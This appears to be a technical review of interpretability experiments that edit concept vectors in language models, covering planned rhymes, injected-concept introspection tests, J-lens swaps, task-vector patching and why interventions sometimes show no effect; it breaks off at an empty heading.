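Concept edits have changed the last word of a poem, the number of legs a model says an animal has, and a model's report about its own activations. These experiments use both meanings of "single token". Some edit one token position, so they can show where in the text the model holds a concept. Others swap the vectors of two vocabulary tokens at every position, which can identify a direction and a range of layers but not a position.

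### A planned rhyme at a line break

A model writing a rhyming couplet could improvise, looking for a rhyme only at the end of the second line, or it could choose the last word in advance and write towards it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) expected Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to improvise. Their example begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model's most likely second line is "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

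Researchers trained a second network to imitate the model's MLP layers with 30 million units called features. Each feature is active on few inputs and often corresponds to a recognisable concept, so it can serve as a concept vector. The researchers traced back from "rabbit" and found features that contributed to it at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features at "it" activated features for words with a matching sound, which in turn activated features for both "rabbit" and "habit".

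This trace describes the imitation of Haiku, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the trace by editing Haiku itself. They edited one token position, the line break, over a range of layers.

| Run | Edit at the line break | Effect on the second line |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | It ends in "rabbit" |
| Suppressed | Lower "rabbit" | The words leading up to the ending change to suit "habit" |
| Activated | Lower "rabbit" and "habit", raise "green" | "Green" becomes more likely as the last word |

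The "green" feature came from a different poem. The same edit had no effect at other positions, which is a useful control because those positions also have a path to the end of the line.

The suppressed run shows that the plan affects more than the last word. In the clean run, the "rabbit" features at the line break also contributed to the word "like" through features for comparisons. With "rabbit" suppressed, the model wrote a different transition that could lead to "habit".

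Lindsey and colleagues then added "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems. The model ended its line with the added word in 70% of cases. For example, after "The silver moon casts its gentle light," the model wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night" without an edit. Adding "green" gave "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and adding "rabbit" gave a line ending in "a lone white rabbit".

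The paper doesn't report how often unedited poems end in either word, but few would by chance. The edited lines no longer rhyme, so the added word overrode the rhyme. One of the sample lines for "rabbit" ends in "a timid hare", which suggests the feature represents the animal as well as the word.

The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. Haiku may not always plan, or their features may miss some plans. Their tracing also worked on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their case studies from those. The experiment is good evidence that Haiku can hold a planned word at a line break, but it does not show how often this happens. *What's the plan?* (2026), which compares planning across several language models, reports circuits similar to Haiku's.

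### Two positions, two parts of a question

Lindsey and colleagues also edited different parts of the same question at different positions. They asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In one edit, they replaced early-layer features for size at the position of "small" with features for heat from an English prompt about "hot". The model then gave the opposite of "hot" in each prompt's language.

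Replacing middle-layer features for "antonym" at the last token of the prompt with features for "synonym", taken from an English prompt, made Haiku give a synonym of "small" in each language. Editing the word and editing the operation (antonym or synonym) therefore had separate effects at separate positions, and neither edit changed the output language.

For the synonym edit, the researchers set the features to six times their activation in an ordinary synonym prompt. The edit began to work at about four times that level. An edit this strong could damage the model, but damage alone would be unlikely to produce the right synonym in three languages.

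### Naming the position of an injected concept

The rhyme and antonym edits change what the model writes about. A model can sometimes also report where someone has edited its activations. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave models a list of ten labelled words, each one token long. In an injected run, they added a concept vector at one of the ten positions, and in a clean run they added none. The text was the same in both, and the model had to name the edited position or answer "none".

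They built the concept vectors from "Tell me about {concept}" prompts, much as the Anthropic researchers did, and rescaled them to length 1. The injection was

new h = h + α‖h‖v

where ‖h‖ is the length of the original activation. The best values of α were 3 for Qwen3-4B, 6 for Llama-3.1-8B and 5 for Gemma-3-12B. The added vector was therefore three to six times as long as the activation itself. In the running example, where h has a length of 5.9, α = 3 would add a vector of length 17.7.

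The researchers took the highest-scoring of the eleven allowed answers at the first output position, before the model had written anything that could have influenced its answer. They used digits, letters and number words as labels, each either in order or shuffled. The table shows averages over these six settings.

| Model | Correct position, injected runs | Correct "none", clean runs |
|---|---|---|
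| Qwen3-4B | 54.5% | 89.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.3% | 62.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66.0% | 87.8% |

Random guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time. The averages combine settings with very different results. With digits in order, Llama named the correct position in 71.6% of injected runs and answered "none" in 70% of clean runs. With shuffled digits, it answered "none" in only 4 of 30 clean runs, so its reports of an injection in that setting are weak evidence that one occurred.

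Zou and colleagues screened a large vocabulary, kept the 300 concepts that models located best, and tested on 100 of them with new lists of words. Accuracy would probably be lower for a concept chosen at random.

Random vectors of the same length did not produce the effect. With these vectors, the models named the correct position in 0.8%, 6.7% and 0% of runs, and reported an injection about as often as in clean runs, or less often. Replacing a listed word with another, without injecting anything, led the models to name its position at most 11.1% of the time. The direction of the added vector therefore matters, but this does not settle whether the reports count as introspection.

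#### Patching the attention heads

To find out how the injection affects the answer, Zou and colleagues patched attention heads, the units within an attention layer that each move information between positions. They replaced the heads' outputs at the last token of the prompt, which is a different position from the injection.

They identified two groups of heads, which they call gate heads and router heads. Gate heads affect whether the model reports an injection at all. They searched the middle layers for sets of 32 gate heads, about 3–4% of all the heads in each model. Router heads affect which position the model names. Each model has only one or two of these, in a single later layer.

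Patching the gate heads changed the report in both directions:

| Model | Names a position in a clean run | Same, with gate outputs from an injected run | Answers "none" in an injected run | Same, with gate outputs from a clean run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 10.6% | 41.8% | 37.7% | 81.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.2% | 69.3% | 25.3% | 60.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 12.2% | 62.6% | 23.8% | 80.7% |

Copying only the router heads' outputs from an injected run into clean runs changed how often the model reported a position by less than 6 percentage points. These outputs contained information about the location, but the model rarely reported it without the corresponding change in the gate heads.

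Patching in outputs from two different injections separated the groups further. For example, the gate outputs might come from an injection at position 3 and the router outputs from one at position 7. The models named the router's position in 38–40% of runs and the gate's position in only 3–5%. In most of the remaining runs, Qwen and Gemma answered "none", while Llama more often named one of the other eight positions. The separation is incomplete, because patching the router heads also had some effect on how often the models reported an injection.

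Adding a vector at a listed word increased the router heads' attention to the token just after it. When Zou and colleagues redirected this attention to the token after a different word, Qwen named the new position in 63% of runs, Llama in 70% and Gemma in 36%. Gemma still named the position where the vector was added in 28% of runs, so it probably has other ways to pass on the location.

Some concepts were much easier to locate than others, even though the injections had the same relative length. An attention head gives a position more weight when a vector there, the key, matches a vector at the reading position, the query. For the easier concepts, the main change in the keys was only 8–22% larger, but its match with the query was 20–80% stronger. The change's match with the gate heads' queries therefore seemed to matter more than its size.

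### Which sentence contains the injection

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, ran a similar test with sentences on the same Llama model. They added a concept vector at every token of one sentence out of ten and asked the model which sentence had the injection. Accuracy reached 88% for injections at layer 2, against 10% by chance. At layers 3 and 4, the best results in the examples they report were 76% and 65%. From layer 11 onwards, accuracy was at or below chance.

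The 88% is not directly comparable with Llama's 71.6% in the ten-word test. Hahami and colleagues edited several positions at once, and their prompt made the model's answer begin with a statement that it had detected an injection, which ruled out the answer "none". The 88% is also the best result from 77 combinations of layer and strength, although chance selection could not explain a gap this large.

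A related test ruled out the possibility that the model was only detecting that something had been disturbed. The researchers injected the same concept into two sentences at different strengths and asked Llama which injection was stronger. It was right up to 83% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, but again only for injections in early layers.

Early injections may work best because they leave more layers for the answer to form. In a version with five sentences and an injection at layer 2, every attention head at layer 3 increased its attention to the correct sentence more than to any other. But the answer took longer to form at the final position, where a logit-lens readout was 28% accurate at layer 4, 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20, with chance at 20%. An injection at layer 20 would leave only the last few layers for the answer to form. The added vector's effect on the residual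 stream also faded as it passed through the layers.

This makes early layers a good place to inject a concept that the model must report, but it does not mean that the model normally represents these concepts there. In the ten-word test, the best layers were also 0 and 3, far below the middle layers where the J-lens finds readable concepts in Claude.

### Swapping one vocabulary token's vector for another

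*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes several prompts whose answer depends on an unstated concept that the model has to work out for itself. The researchers found this concept in the J-lens, then swapped its coordinate with that of an alternative. "Single token" here means a vocabulary token.

| Task | Swap | Clean answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
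| Number of legs on the animal that spins webs | "spider" to "ant" | "8" | "6" |
| Couplet beginning "The soldier marched into the night," | "fight" to "light" | "coming fight" | "morning light" |
| Opposite of "small", asked in Chinese | "big" and "bigger" to "long" and "longer" | 大 ("big") | 长 ("long") |
| Whether to repeat choice A after a good outcome | Words for repeating to words for switching | "A" | "B" |

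Each of the first three swaps inserted something other than the new answer. Swapping in "ant" led to a number, and swapping in the English words "long" and "longer" led to a Chinese word. In the couplet, the swap changed "coming" to "morning" before the model reached the rhyme, much like the edit to "rabbit" in Haiku.

These swaps act at every token position in the prompt, over a band of layers. They show that the answer depends on the "spider" direction in those layers, but they don't show at which word the model represents the concept. The J-lens displayed "fight" at the start of the couplet's second line, which suggests that the model represents that concept there. Testing this would require an edit at that position alone, like the edit at the line break in Haiku.

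#### Two-step questions

Lindsey and colleagues had already changed an unstated intermediate step in Claude 3.5 Haiku's processing of a factual prompt. The model completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". When they suppressed features for Texas and activated features for California, its output changed to "Sacramento".

The J-lens experiment tested 50 such questions, with swap targets drawn at random from the same category. A swap counted as successful only if the model's most likely answer became the one that fitted the new concept. Swaps succeeded in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

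Swapping the intermediate concepts "spider" and "ant" could change the answer without changing a reasoning step if the "spider" vector contains some of the "8" direction and the "ant" vector some of the "6" direction. To check this, the researchers compared swaps of intermediate concepts with direct swaps of the answers in different ranges of layers. If the intermediate swaps worked only through this overlap, both kinds should take effect at the same depth. The intermediate swaps took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. This supports the two-step explanation, in which the model uses "spider" before it has computed "8".

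#### One swap for many questions

If a concept vector represents France, replacing it should correctly change the answer to any question about France. The researchers replaced the "France" vector with the "China" vector in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and Claude gave the corresponding answers for China.

They repeated this with countries, months, animals and number words. Each category had four kinds of question and twelve swaps between its members, giving 192 trials in total. The correct new answer became the most likely one in 76 trials (40%), and in 101 (53%) at double strength.

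Double strength changes each coordinate by twice as much as an exact exchange would. In the earlier example, the activation (3, 1, 5) had coordinates of 2.25 for the source and 1.25 for the target. At double strength, the source coordinate falls by 2 to 0.25 and the target coordinate rises by 2 to 3.25.

Swaps worked more reliably when the concept already appeared strongly in the J-lens. The researchers call this strength workspace loading and measure it as the cosine similarity between the clean activation and the concept's J-lens vector, averaged over the positions where the model reads the concept and where it gives the answer. Countries had the highest loading and swapped most reliably, while number words had the lowest and swapped poorly.

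Part of this relationship may come from the swap formula itself, which tends to make only a small edit when a concept has little loading. If the coordinates were 1.35 and 1.25 instead of 2.25 and 1.25, the edit would be a tenth as large. Doubling the strength would make up only a little of that difference.

For number words, the researchers also suggest that the model may compute with small numbers by a route that does not use these directions, or that it may use different directions from the ones the J-lens finds. Testing a fixed-size edit at several strengths would help separate these explanations from the effect of a small edit. Swaps also had no effect on some tasks, even when they worked on other questions about the same text.

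### Testing two parts of a concept vector

The swaps show that J-lens vectors can change an answer, but not that these vectors matter more than other directions that carry the same concept. To test whether they do, the researchers built concept vectors from average activations, without the J-lens, and split each one in two.

One part of the concept vector lies in what they call the J-space. It is the closest match to the full vector that they can build by adding a few J-lens vectors with positive weights. They have to limit the number because the vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so the full set of J-lens vectors could reproduce almost any activation. The second part is the remainder of the concept vector.

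#### Reporting a chosen item

The researchers first used the task in which Claude thinks of an item, such as a sport, and then names it. They built the J-space part of the concept vector from 16 J-lens vectors. This part accounted for only 6–7% of the vector's variance, measured as a share of its squared length.

They then swapped one item's concept for another's, using the whole J-lens vector for the item's name, the J-space part of the averaged concept vector, or the remaining part of that averaged vector. All edits were the same size. The new item entered the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials with the J-lens vectors, 59% with the J-space parts and 5% with the remaining parts.

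Because the two parts are the same size, this test compares their directions but doesn't measure how much each contributes to the original concept vector's effect. In the original vector, the J-space part is much smaller. If the vector has length 1 and the J-space part has 6.25% of its variance, that part has length 0.25 (0.25² = 0.0625) and the remainder has length about 0.97. The J-space part would then have to be almost four times as effective per unit of length to contribute as much as the remainder.

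Another task gave a similar result. The researchers told Claude that someone might have implanted a thought, injected a concept while Claude read the user's message, and made it begin its answer as if it had detected a thought. Claude named the concept almost as often when they injected only the J-space part of the J-lens vector as when they injected the full vector. It rarely named the concept correctly when they injected the remaining part, even at several times the strength.

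#### Using an unstated step

The J-lens finds directions that make the model more likely to say particular words, so it is less surprising that the J-space matters for naming a concept. Two-step questions are a better test of whether the model also uses these directions to reason.

For 90 such questions, the researchers used the probes described earlier, which average activations over different prompts that imply the same concept. The J-space part, now built from 25 J-lens vectors, accounted for about 10–15% of each probe's variance.

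| What the researchers swapped | New answer became the most likely one |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors of the concepts' names | 60% |
| J-space parts of the probes | 61% |
| Remaining parts of the probes | 28% |
| Remaining parts, with J-space coordinates clamped | 6% |

The 28% success rate suggests that the remaining part has a considerable effect of its own. But later layers could use that part to work out the new concept and then write the concept into the J-space. The clamping test blocks this route by repeating the swap while holding the relevant J-lens coordinates at their values from the clean run. Success then fell to 6%. In the task of naming a chosen item, the corresponding rate fell from 5% to zero.

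This is good evidence that, on these questions, a small part of the concept's representation has most of the effect on the answer. It also shows why the share of variance explained is a poor measure of causal importance. The 6% is harder to interpret, because the clamp blocks the new concept but can also keep the original one active in later layers. If the question was about China and the swap moved the rest of the activation towards France, the model would still receive a clean signal for China. Some of the fall from 28% to 6% may come from the conflict between the two signals.

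### Nanda's replication and reservations

Nanda's replication on Qwen 3.6 27B supported the paper's core claims. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda finds the edits to unstated steps more convincing than the readouts and sees no good alternative explanation for the results on the couplet or the choice between A and B.

For factual questions, Nanda considers a simpler explanation than two-step reasoning. The model might combine a general "French" direction with a direction for capital cities to get "Paris", without first identifying the country. Swapping France would then work because it changes the French part of the answer. In Claude, swapping the intermediate concept and swapping the answer work at different depths, which is evidence against this explanation. But on some prompts in Qwen, the two swaps were about equally effective, so the evidence there is less clear.

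Nanda also expects errors in the J-lens vectors to harm edits more than readouts. For example, suppose the model represents a concept with an amount of 10 along a direction u, and the J-lens vector v has a cosine of 0.8 with u. The score on v is then 8. Subtracting 8v lowers the amount along u by only 6.4, leaving 3.6, and adds an error of length 4.8 at right angles to u. Subtracting more of v would remove more of the concept but increase this error.

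The review accepts the main result but not every detail of how the paper describes the J-space. Some of the evidence for those details may have other explanations or apply only to certain models. Nanda has more doubts about edits when the model writes a long response, because making it say or avoid one word can change everything it writes afterwards.

Nanda and two co-workers also found a concept in Qwen that was not reported in the Claude experiments. Four Chinese tokens, with meanings such as "what does it mean", ranked high in the J-lens on ambiguous sentences. Subtracting their vectors made the model worse at identifying what kind of text it was reading. The researchers call this result preliminary because subtracting a vector can also impair the model in general.

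### Concepts of more than one vocabulary token

The J-lens could find "what does it mean" in Qwen because Qwen's vocabulary contains whole Chinese phrases as single tokens. Most phrases don't have their own token. For "black hole", the J-lens has only a separate vector for each word, and adding the two gives the same result as for "hole black".

Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, solve this by letting the model process the whole phrase. They insert the phrase into a fixed prompt that asks the model to remember a concept and then states that Paris is the capital of France. They record activations during the sentence about Paris, subtract the usual activations at those positions, and take a weighted average. The result should represent the phrase, since nothing else in the prompt varies. They then use the J-lens to convert this vector from the layer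 where they recorded it to the layer they want to edit.

To check the vectors, they split words that normally have their own vocabulary token, such as "airport", into pieces ("air" and "port"). They built a vector from the two pieces and looked for the closest match among the J-lens vectors of 500 whole words. The closest match was the correct word in 98.0–99.8% of cases. Using only the first piece, or averaging the J-lens vectors of both pieces, gave the correct word at most 66.8% of the time.

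#### Swaps between phrases

Gong and colleagues tested edits on 1,200 pairs of fill-in-the-blank questions, in both directions. Each question depends on an unstated phrase. For example, one describes an object with gravity strong enough to trap light and asks for the boundary around it, so the model has to infer "black hole" before it can answer "event horizon". The edit removes this concept and adds the one from the paired question, at the strength it has in that question.

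A clean swap means that the paired question's answer enters the model's ten most likely answers and the original answer leaves them. The researchers also ran the removal and the addition separately:

| Model | Clean swaps, full replacement | Addition only | Removal only | Random addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.2% | 22.2% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 44.2% | 31.8% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
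| Qwen3-14B | 41.9% | 24.8% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 15.7% | 6.8% | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 59.0% | 54.9% | 1.5% | 0.8% |

The new answer entered the top ten in 27.6–60.2% of trials with full replacement. A version based on the R-lens, a variant of the J-lens meant to work better in early layers, gave similar results of up to 60.9%.

When the two halves of the edit were run separately, addition brought in the new answer, while removal almost never did. But removal pushed the original answer out of the top ten in 57–70% of trials, which explains why the full replacement produced more clean swaps. In Llama-3.3-70B, addition alone was nearly enough because it usually displaced the original answer too.

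Adding random vectors of the same size rarely produced the new answer, so the direction of the added vector matters. Gong and colleagues do not report a test that replaces the removal with an equally large random edit, so some of the original answers may have disappeared because the edit disturbed the model rather than because it removed the concept.

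## When the intervention changes nothing

If suppressing or activating a concept has no visible effect, the model may not use the concept for that task. But the researcher may also have edited too few positions, used an inexact vector or measured the wrong thing. Later layers also sometimes undo the edit. Researchers can often tell these explanations apart with a follow-up experiment, because each would lead to different results.

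"Single token" here means one token position, except in the experiments with J-lens vectors, each of which belongs to one vocabulary token.

### A concept spread over several positions

A language model can work out a task from examples in its prompt. After five examples such as "cat" followed by "CAT", it writes the next word in capitals. In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) looked for where Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct represents the task. They used eight tasks, including writing a word in capitals, repeating it and counting its letters.

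A simple classifier identified the task with 100% accuracy from the activation at the last token of the fifth example, from layer 4 of 28 onwards. Cheng and Zhang replaced that activation with the average from ten prompts for a different task, but the model never switched to the other task, whichever layer they patched. Patching the first token of the new input also failed at every layer. Setting the activation at the last example token to zero at layer 14 did not lower accuracy on the original task.

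They then patched many positions at once. At layer 8, they replaced the activations at every token of the five example outputs. When the prompt's examples repeated a word and the inserted activations came from prompts about capitals, the model wrote capitals in 94% of 50 trials. Replacing the example inputs as well raised this to 96%, while replacing only the inputs never worked. For three pairs of tasks, Cheng and Zhang also varied the number of output positions they replaced:

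| Output positions replaced | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 | All (about 19) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model switches task | 0% | 0% | 1% | 1% | 10% | 90% |

Cheng and Zhang conclude that each output position contributes necessary information. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with their finding that zeroing one position did no harm. A simpler reading is that the positions are redundant. Changing one position has little effect while 18 others still indicate the original task, and even nine intact positions are usually enough to preserve it.

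The paper's title is also broader than its evidence. The single-position patches covered the last example token, the separator after it and the first token of the new input. They did not cover the last token of the prompt, where Variengien and Winsor's patches moved a request from one prompt to another. The obvious next experiment is to patch that position at each layer. If that worked, the task would be spread over the examples but concentrated at a single position later in the prompt.

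The 96% is also the result for one favourable pair. Across all 56 ordered pairs of tasks, replacing the output positions switched the task in 16.7% of trials on average, and only 7 pairs reached 50%. If replacing all the examples' activations cannot switch the task, the failure of a single-position patch on the same pair is not evidence about where the task is. A single position can therefore be tested fairly only on the seven pairs where the larger patch works. With ten test inputs per pair, that leaves 70 informative trials per layer instead of 560.

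Patching never worked between "write in capitals" and "write in capitals and add a full stop", or between answering the same counting task with "5" and with "five". But it worked in 95–100% of trials between two versions of a sentiment task, one with the labels "positive" and "negative" and the other with "good" and "bad". The activations apparently carry the form of the expected output along with the operation.

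### Task vectors in prompts without examples

Earlier work seems to contradict this result. Researchers had made models perform a task by inserting a single vector into a prompt without examples. The vector was either a *task vector*, which is the activation at one position and layer of a prompt with examples, or a *function vector*, which is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads.

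When a prompt has no examples, the inserted vector is the only information about the task, but in Cheng and Zhang's prompts, later layers could still get information about the original task from the intact examples. Inserting their single-position averages into prompts without examples would test whether this difference explains the different results. If the model then performed the task, one position would be enough to specify it, though not to override competing examples.

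How well these vectors work also depends on the model. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested them on up to 36 models from 14 families and on 11 tasks, such as giving antonyms, naming capitals and translating words. It compared each model's accuracy with an inserted vector to its accuracy with five examples in the prompt. The table shows how many combinations of model and task reached each level.

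| Share of five-example accuracy | Function vectors, default settings | Function vectors, best settings | Task vectors, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | 47% | 76% | 69% |
| At least 75% | 37% | 68% | 54% |
| At least 90% | 20% | 52% | 35% |
| 100% | 12% | 28% | 16% |

The last two columns show the best result from a search over settings, so they are biased upward. Even so, in about a quarter of combinations, no function vector recovered half of the five-example accuracy.

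The search also shows that a researcher can easily get a false null. In one 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, function vectors for naming capitals had no effect until they combined the outputs of 128 attention heads, about 10% of the total, and they kept improving up to 512. A researcher who stopped at 16 heads, one of the default settings, would have reported that the method fails on this model. The best layer also varied widely between models and tasks, and Da Silva and colleagues found no architectural feature that explained the differences. Either a null result or a success in one model is therefore weak evidence about another.

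### An inexact concept vector

An intervention at the right position and layer can still change nothing if its vector points in slightly the wrong direction. In Qwen 3.6-27B, for example, subtracting large multiples of the J-lens vectors for the Chinese vocabulary tokens for "what does it mean" changed the output, but projecting the same vectors out of the activations generally had no effect.

One of the prompts was "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat." In the clean run, Qwen recognised the pun on "beat". When the researchers subtracted the vectors, it replied with nutrition facts. They generated 50 responses per prompt and chose the highest strength at which the text stayed coherent. They repeated the search for the best strength with random directions, which had little or no effect.

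They suggest that the J-lens vector only approximates the direction the model uses, which is the problem Nanda expects with such edits. In the earlier example with a cosine of 0.8, projection left 3.6 of the original 10 units of the concept. In general, at a cosine of c it leaves a share of 1 − c², provided that nothing else in the activation overlaps with the vector. Removing all of the concept requires subtracting 1/c² times as much:

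| Cosine between the vector and the true direction | Concept left after projection | Strength needed to remove all of it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 10% | 1.1 times the projection |
| 0.8 | 36% | 1.6 times |
| 0.5 | 75% | 4 times |
| 0.3 | 91% | 11 times |

Repeating the projection at the next layer does not help if the vector has the same direction there, because the score on it is already 0. Subtracting more does help, but it also increases the error at right angles to the true direction. In the example with a cosine of 0.8, removing the concept completely raises that error from 4.8 to 7.5.

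The Qwen result has another possible explanation. A large subtraction can push the concept's score far below zero, and the model may be responding to that unusual value rather than to the concept's absence. A dose-response curve would help distinguish the two explanations. If the vector is inexact, the effect should grow as the remaining amount of the concept approaches zero, and a more accurate vector should work with ordinary projection. If the negative score is the cause, the effect should appear only at strengths well beyond that point.

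#### The right label but the wrong variable

Sometimes the vector is wrong in a more basic way. When Qwen calculated a least common multiple (LCM), the vocabulary token "gcd", for greatest common divisor, appeared in the J-lens. This suggested that the model was using the formula

LCM(a, b) = a × b / GCD(a, b)

Editing the J-lens vector for "gcd" had no causal effect on the answer. The researchers then built vectors for specific GCD values. For the value 9, they averaged the activations at the last token of 20 prompts whose two numbers had a GCD of 9, then subtracted the average over all GCD values. They did the same for 3, then swapped the two vectors at every prompt position in one layer.

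For 27 and 90, the product is 2,430 and the GCD is 9, so the LCM is 270. After the swap from 9 to 3, Qwen answered 810, which is 2,430/3. General damage probably wouldn't produce exactly this number. The vectors probably don't contain the answer itself either, because each one averages over many pairs of numbers with different LCMs.

Removing the J-lens vector for the word "gcd" may not affect the number used in the calculation, because the word only names the operation. A null result can therefore mean that the readout was a useful hint about the computation without being part of it.

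Patching the whole activation helps distinguish these cases from a poor choice of position. The patch needs no concept vector, so if it changes the answer when the vector edit did not, the position and layer are suitable and the vector is the likely problem. If the patch also fails, a better vector at the same position and layer is unlikely to help.

### Information the model does not use for the task

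A concept can be present, and the vector accurate, without affecting the answer. The best evidence for this comes from applying the same edit to several tasks. The swap of "Spanish" for "French" in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* was part of such a comparison. The researchers used eight passages, each in a language that the text did not name, and edited Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the positions of the question. These are the results for a Spanish passage:

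| Task | Clean run | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | "Spanish" | "French" |
| Name a famous author in this language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Say whether the passage switches language partway through | "Yes" | "Yes" |

"Spanish" appeared in the J-lens about equally often in all these tasks. The first three rows show that the edit was strong enough and the direction accurate enough to change an answer, which makes the failure in the last two rows much more informative than it would be alone. The researchers conclude that continuing a text and detecting a change of language do not depend on this direction.

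The researchers edited only the positions of the question, so Claude could still identify the language by attending directly to the Spanish words in the passage as it continued the text. Swapping the vectors at every position would test this. If Claude still continued in Spanish, that would be much stronger evidence that it does not use the direction for this task.

The line-width experiment edited every position. Claude read eleven passages with lines of a fixed width, then continued the text, reported the width, or gave the first letter of the width written as a word. In one example, the researchers mapped the J-lens vectors of numbers in the forties to those of numbers in the sixties. The reported width changed from "46" to "65" and the first letter from "F" to "S", but Claude still broke its lines at the same place.

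However, no numbers appeared in the J-lens while Claude was continuing the text, and a swap does almost nothing when both coordinates are near zero. The swap was therefore almost certain to leave the line breaks unchanged. This result is consistent with the model tracking line width by other directions, but the missing numbers in the readout had already suggested that. A stronger test would be to add the "66" vector at a fixed strength large enough to change the reported width.

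#### Removing many concepts at once

The same researchers ran a broader version of this comparison. They removed the ten most active J-lens directions at each position over a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to output. With the largest band, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while scores for classifying sentiment, judging grammar and finding answers in a passage hardly changed.

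A suppression experiment may also find little effect when the model writes out its reasoning, because the model can read the concept again from its own text. On maths word problems, removing the directions did much less harm when Claude wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. The researchers' explanation is that the written steps replace what the model would otherwise have to keep in its activations. Repeating the experiment with the model giving only the answer tests for this.

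### Compensation by later components

Other components can make up for a suppressed one, which is usually called *self-repair*. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) showed that after researchers removed one attention layer's output, another layer contributed more to the answer. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured the effect of removing single attention heads in several models and found that other components partly made up for many heads in later layers.

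To measure the repair, researchers calculate how far the logit difference would fall if every other component kept its clean output, then compare this with the actual fall. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found a repair of 0.97 logits after the removal of ten attention heads from GPT-2 XL. Suppose those heads had directly contributed 2 logits to a clean difference of 4. Removing them would lower the difference by only 1.03 instead of 2, so the heads would seem about half as important as they are.

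#### Backups and counterweights

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that "repair" has a simpler mechanism than a backup that switches on when something is missing. Suppose one neuron adds 4 to the logit difference and a later neuron always subtracts a quarter of that amount. Together they contribute 4 − 1 = 3. Removing the first neuron also ends the subtraction, so the logit difference falls by 3 instead of 4. This looks like a repair of 1, although no component has switched on.

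They tested this in four models that judged statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the total effect on the answer. Ahmad and colleagues changed these neurons' signal in steps, from its normal value through a neutral midpoint to its value for the opposite answer. If λ is 1 at the normal value, 0 at the midpoint and −1 at the opposite value, their formula for a later unit's contribution is

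E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part that does not depend on the edited neurons, and γ is a fixed coefficient. A negative γ means the unit counteracts the signal, like the later neuron in the example above. A backup would give a different curve, which would stay flat at first and rise only once the signal was weak enough.

Of the 81 later units the researchers tested, 68 responded reliably to the signal, and 52 of those worked against it. These proportions do not describe the whole model, because the researchers had selected units connected with words for truth and falsehood. Straight lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the contributions at two values in between fairly well, but beyond λ = −1 the response levelled off and the formula no longer held.

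The GPT-2 XL result does not settle which explanation is right. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* attributes 0.51 of the 0.97 logits to a "backup response", but this category includes any increase from the remaining components outside one known group of suppressing heads. Some of the 0.51 could therefore come from counterweights that were already present.

The size of the compensation matters more than its mechanism for interpreting a null result. The compensation in these experiments was partial, so it explains a surprisingly small effect better than it explains the absence of any effect.

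#### Layers that reverse the previous layer

Activating a concept can run into a similar problem. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous one had added. The average cosine between neighbouring contributions was about −0.2, which means that the later one cancels 20% of the earlier one if both are equally long.

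The correction also grew when the researchers strengthened the earlier layer's contribution, so it is a response to that contribution. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why steering often needs very large strengths. This is plausible, but the correction affects some directions and reinforces others, so a researcher would have to check it for each concept vector. The correction also cannot explain self-repair in general, since GPT-2 shows self-repair without this pattern.

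#### Finding out whether the concept comes back

Attention can also restore a concept from another position. If a researcher removes a landmark from the activation at the last prompt token in layer 15, attention in layer 16 may copy it back from the tokens of the landmark's name.

To check whether later layers compensated for the edit, a researcher can read the concept's score in those layers. If the score returns to its clean value, the researcher can hold it at the edited value in every later layer. An effect that appears only then was probably hidden by compensation. Anthropic's clamping test on two-step questions instead held coordinates at their clean values to stop a new concept from forming.

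### Tests too weak to find an effect

Researchers can also miss a real effect by intervening at the wrong layer. In Cheng and Zhang's best pair of tasks, replacing the examples' activations worked in 96% of trials at layer 8, 30% at layer 12 and 10% at layer 16. Someone who had tried only layer 16 would have found almost no effect. The replacement worked in only 5% of trials at layer 0, possibly because the inserted activations were averages over prompts with different words, and an average of ten unrelated words is not a usable example.

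A single wrong setting can make an intervention appear not to work. A researcher tried to repair two models that had learned to give bad medical advice. The repair replaced the outputs of selected attention heads with those from the original models. This worked in Qwen2.5-7B but at first barely changed Llama-3.1-8B. The search for heads rejected any that moved scores on unrelated science questions beyond a limit, and the limit set for Qwen ruled out nearly every candidate in Llama. After the researcher loosened it, safe answers in Llama rose from 3 to 19 out of 30.

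#### Measures that hide the effect

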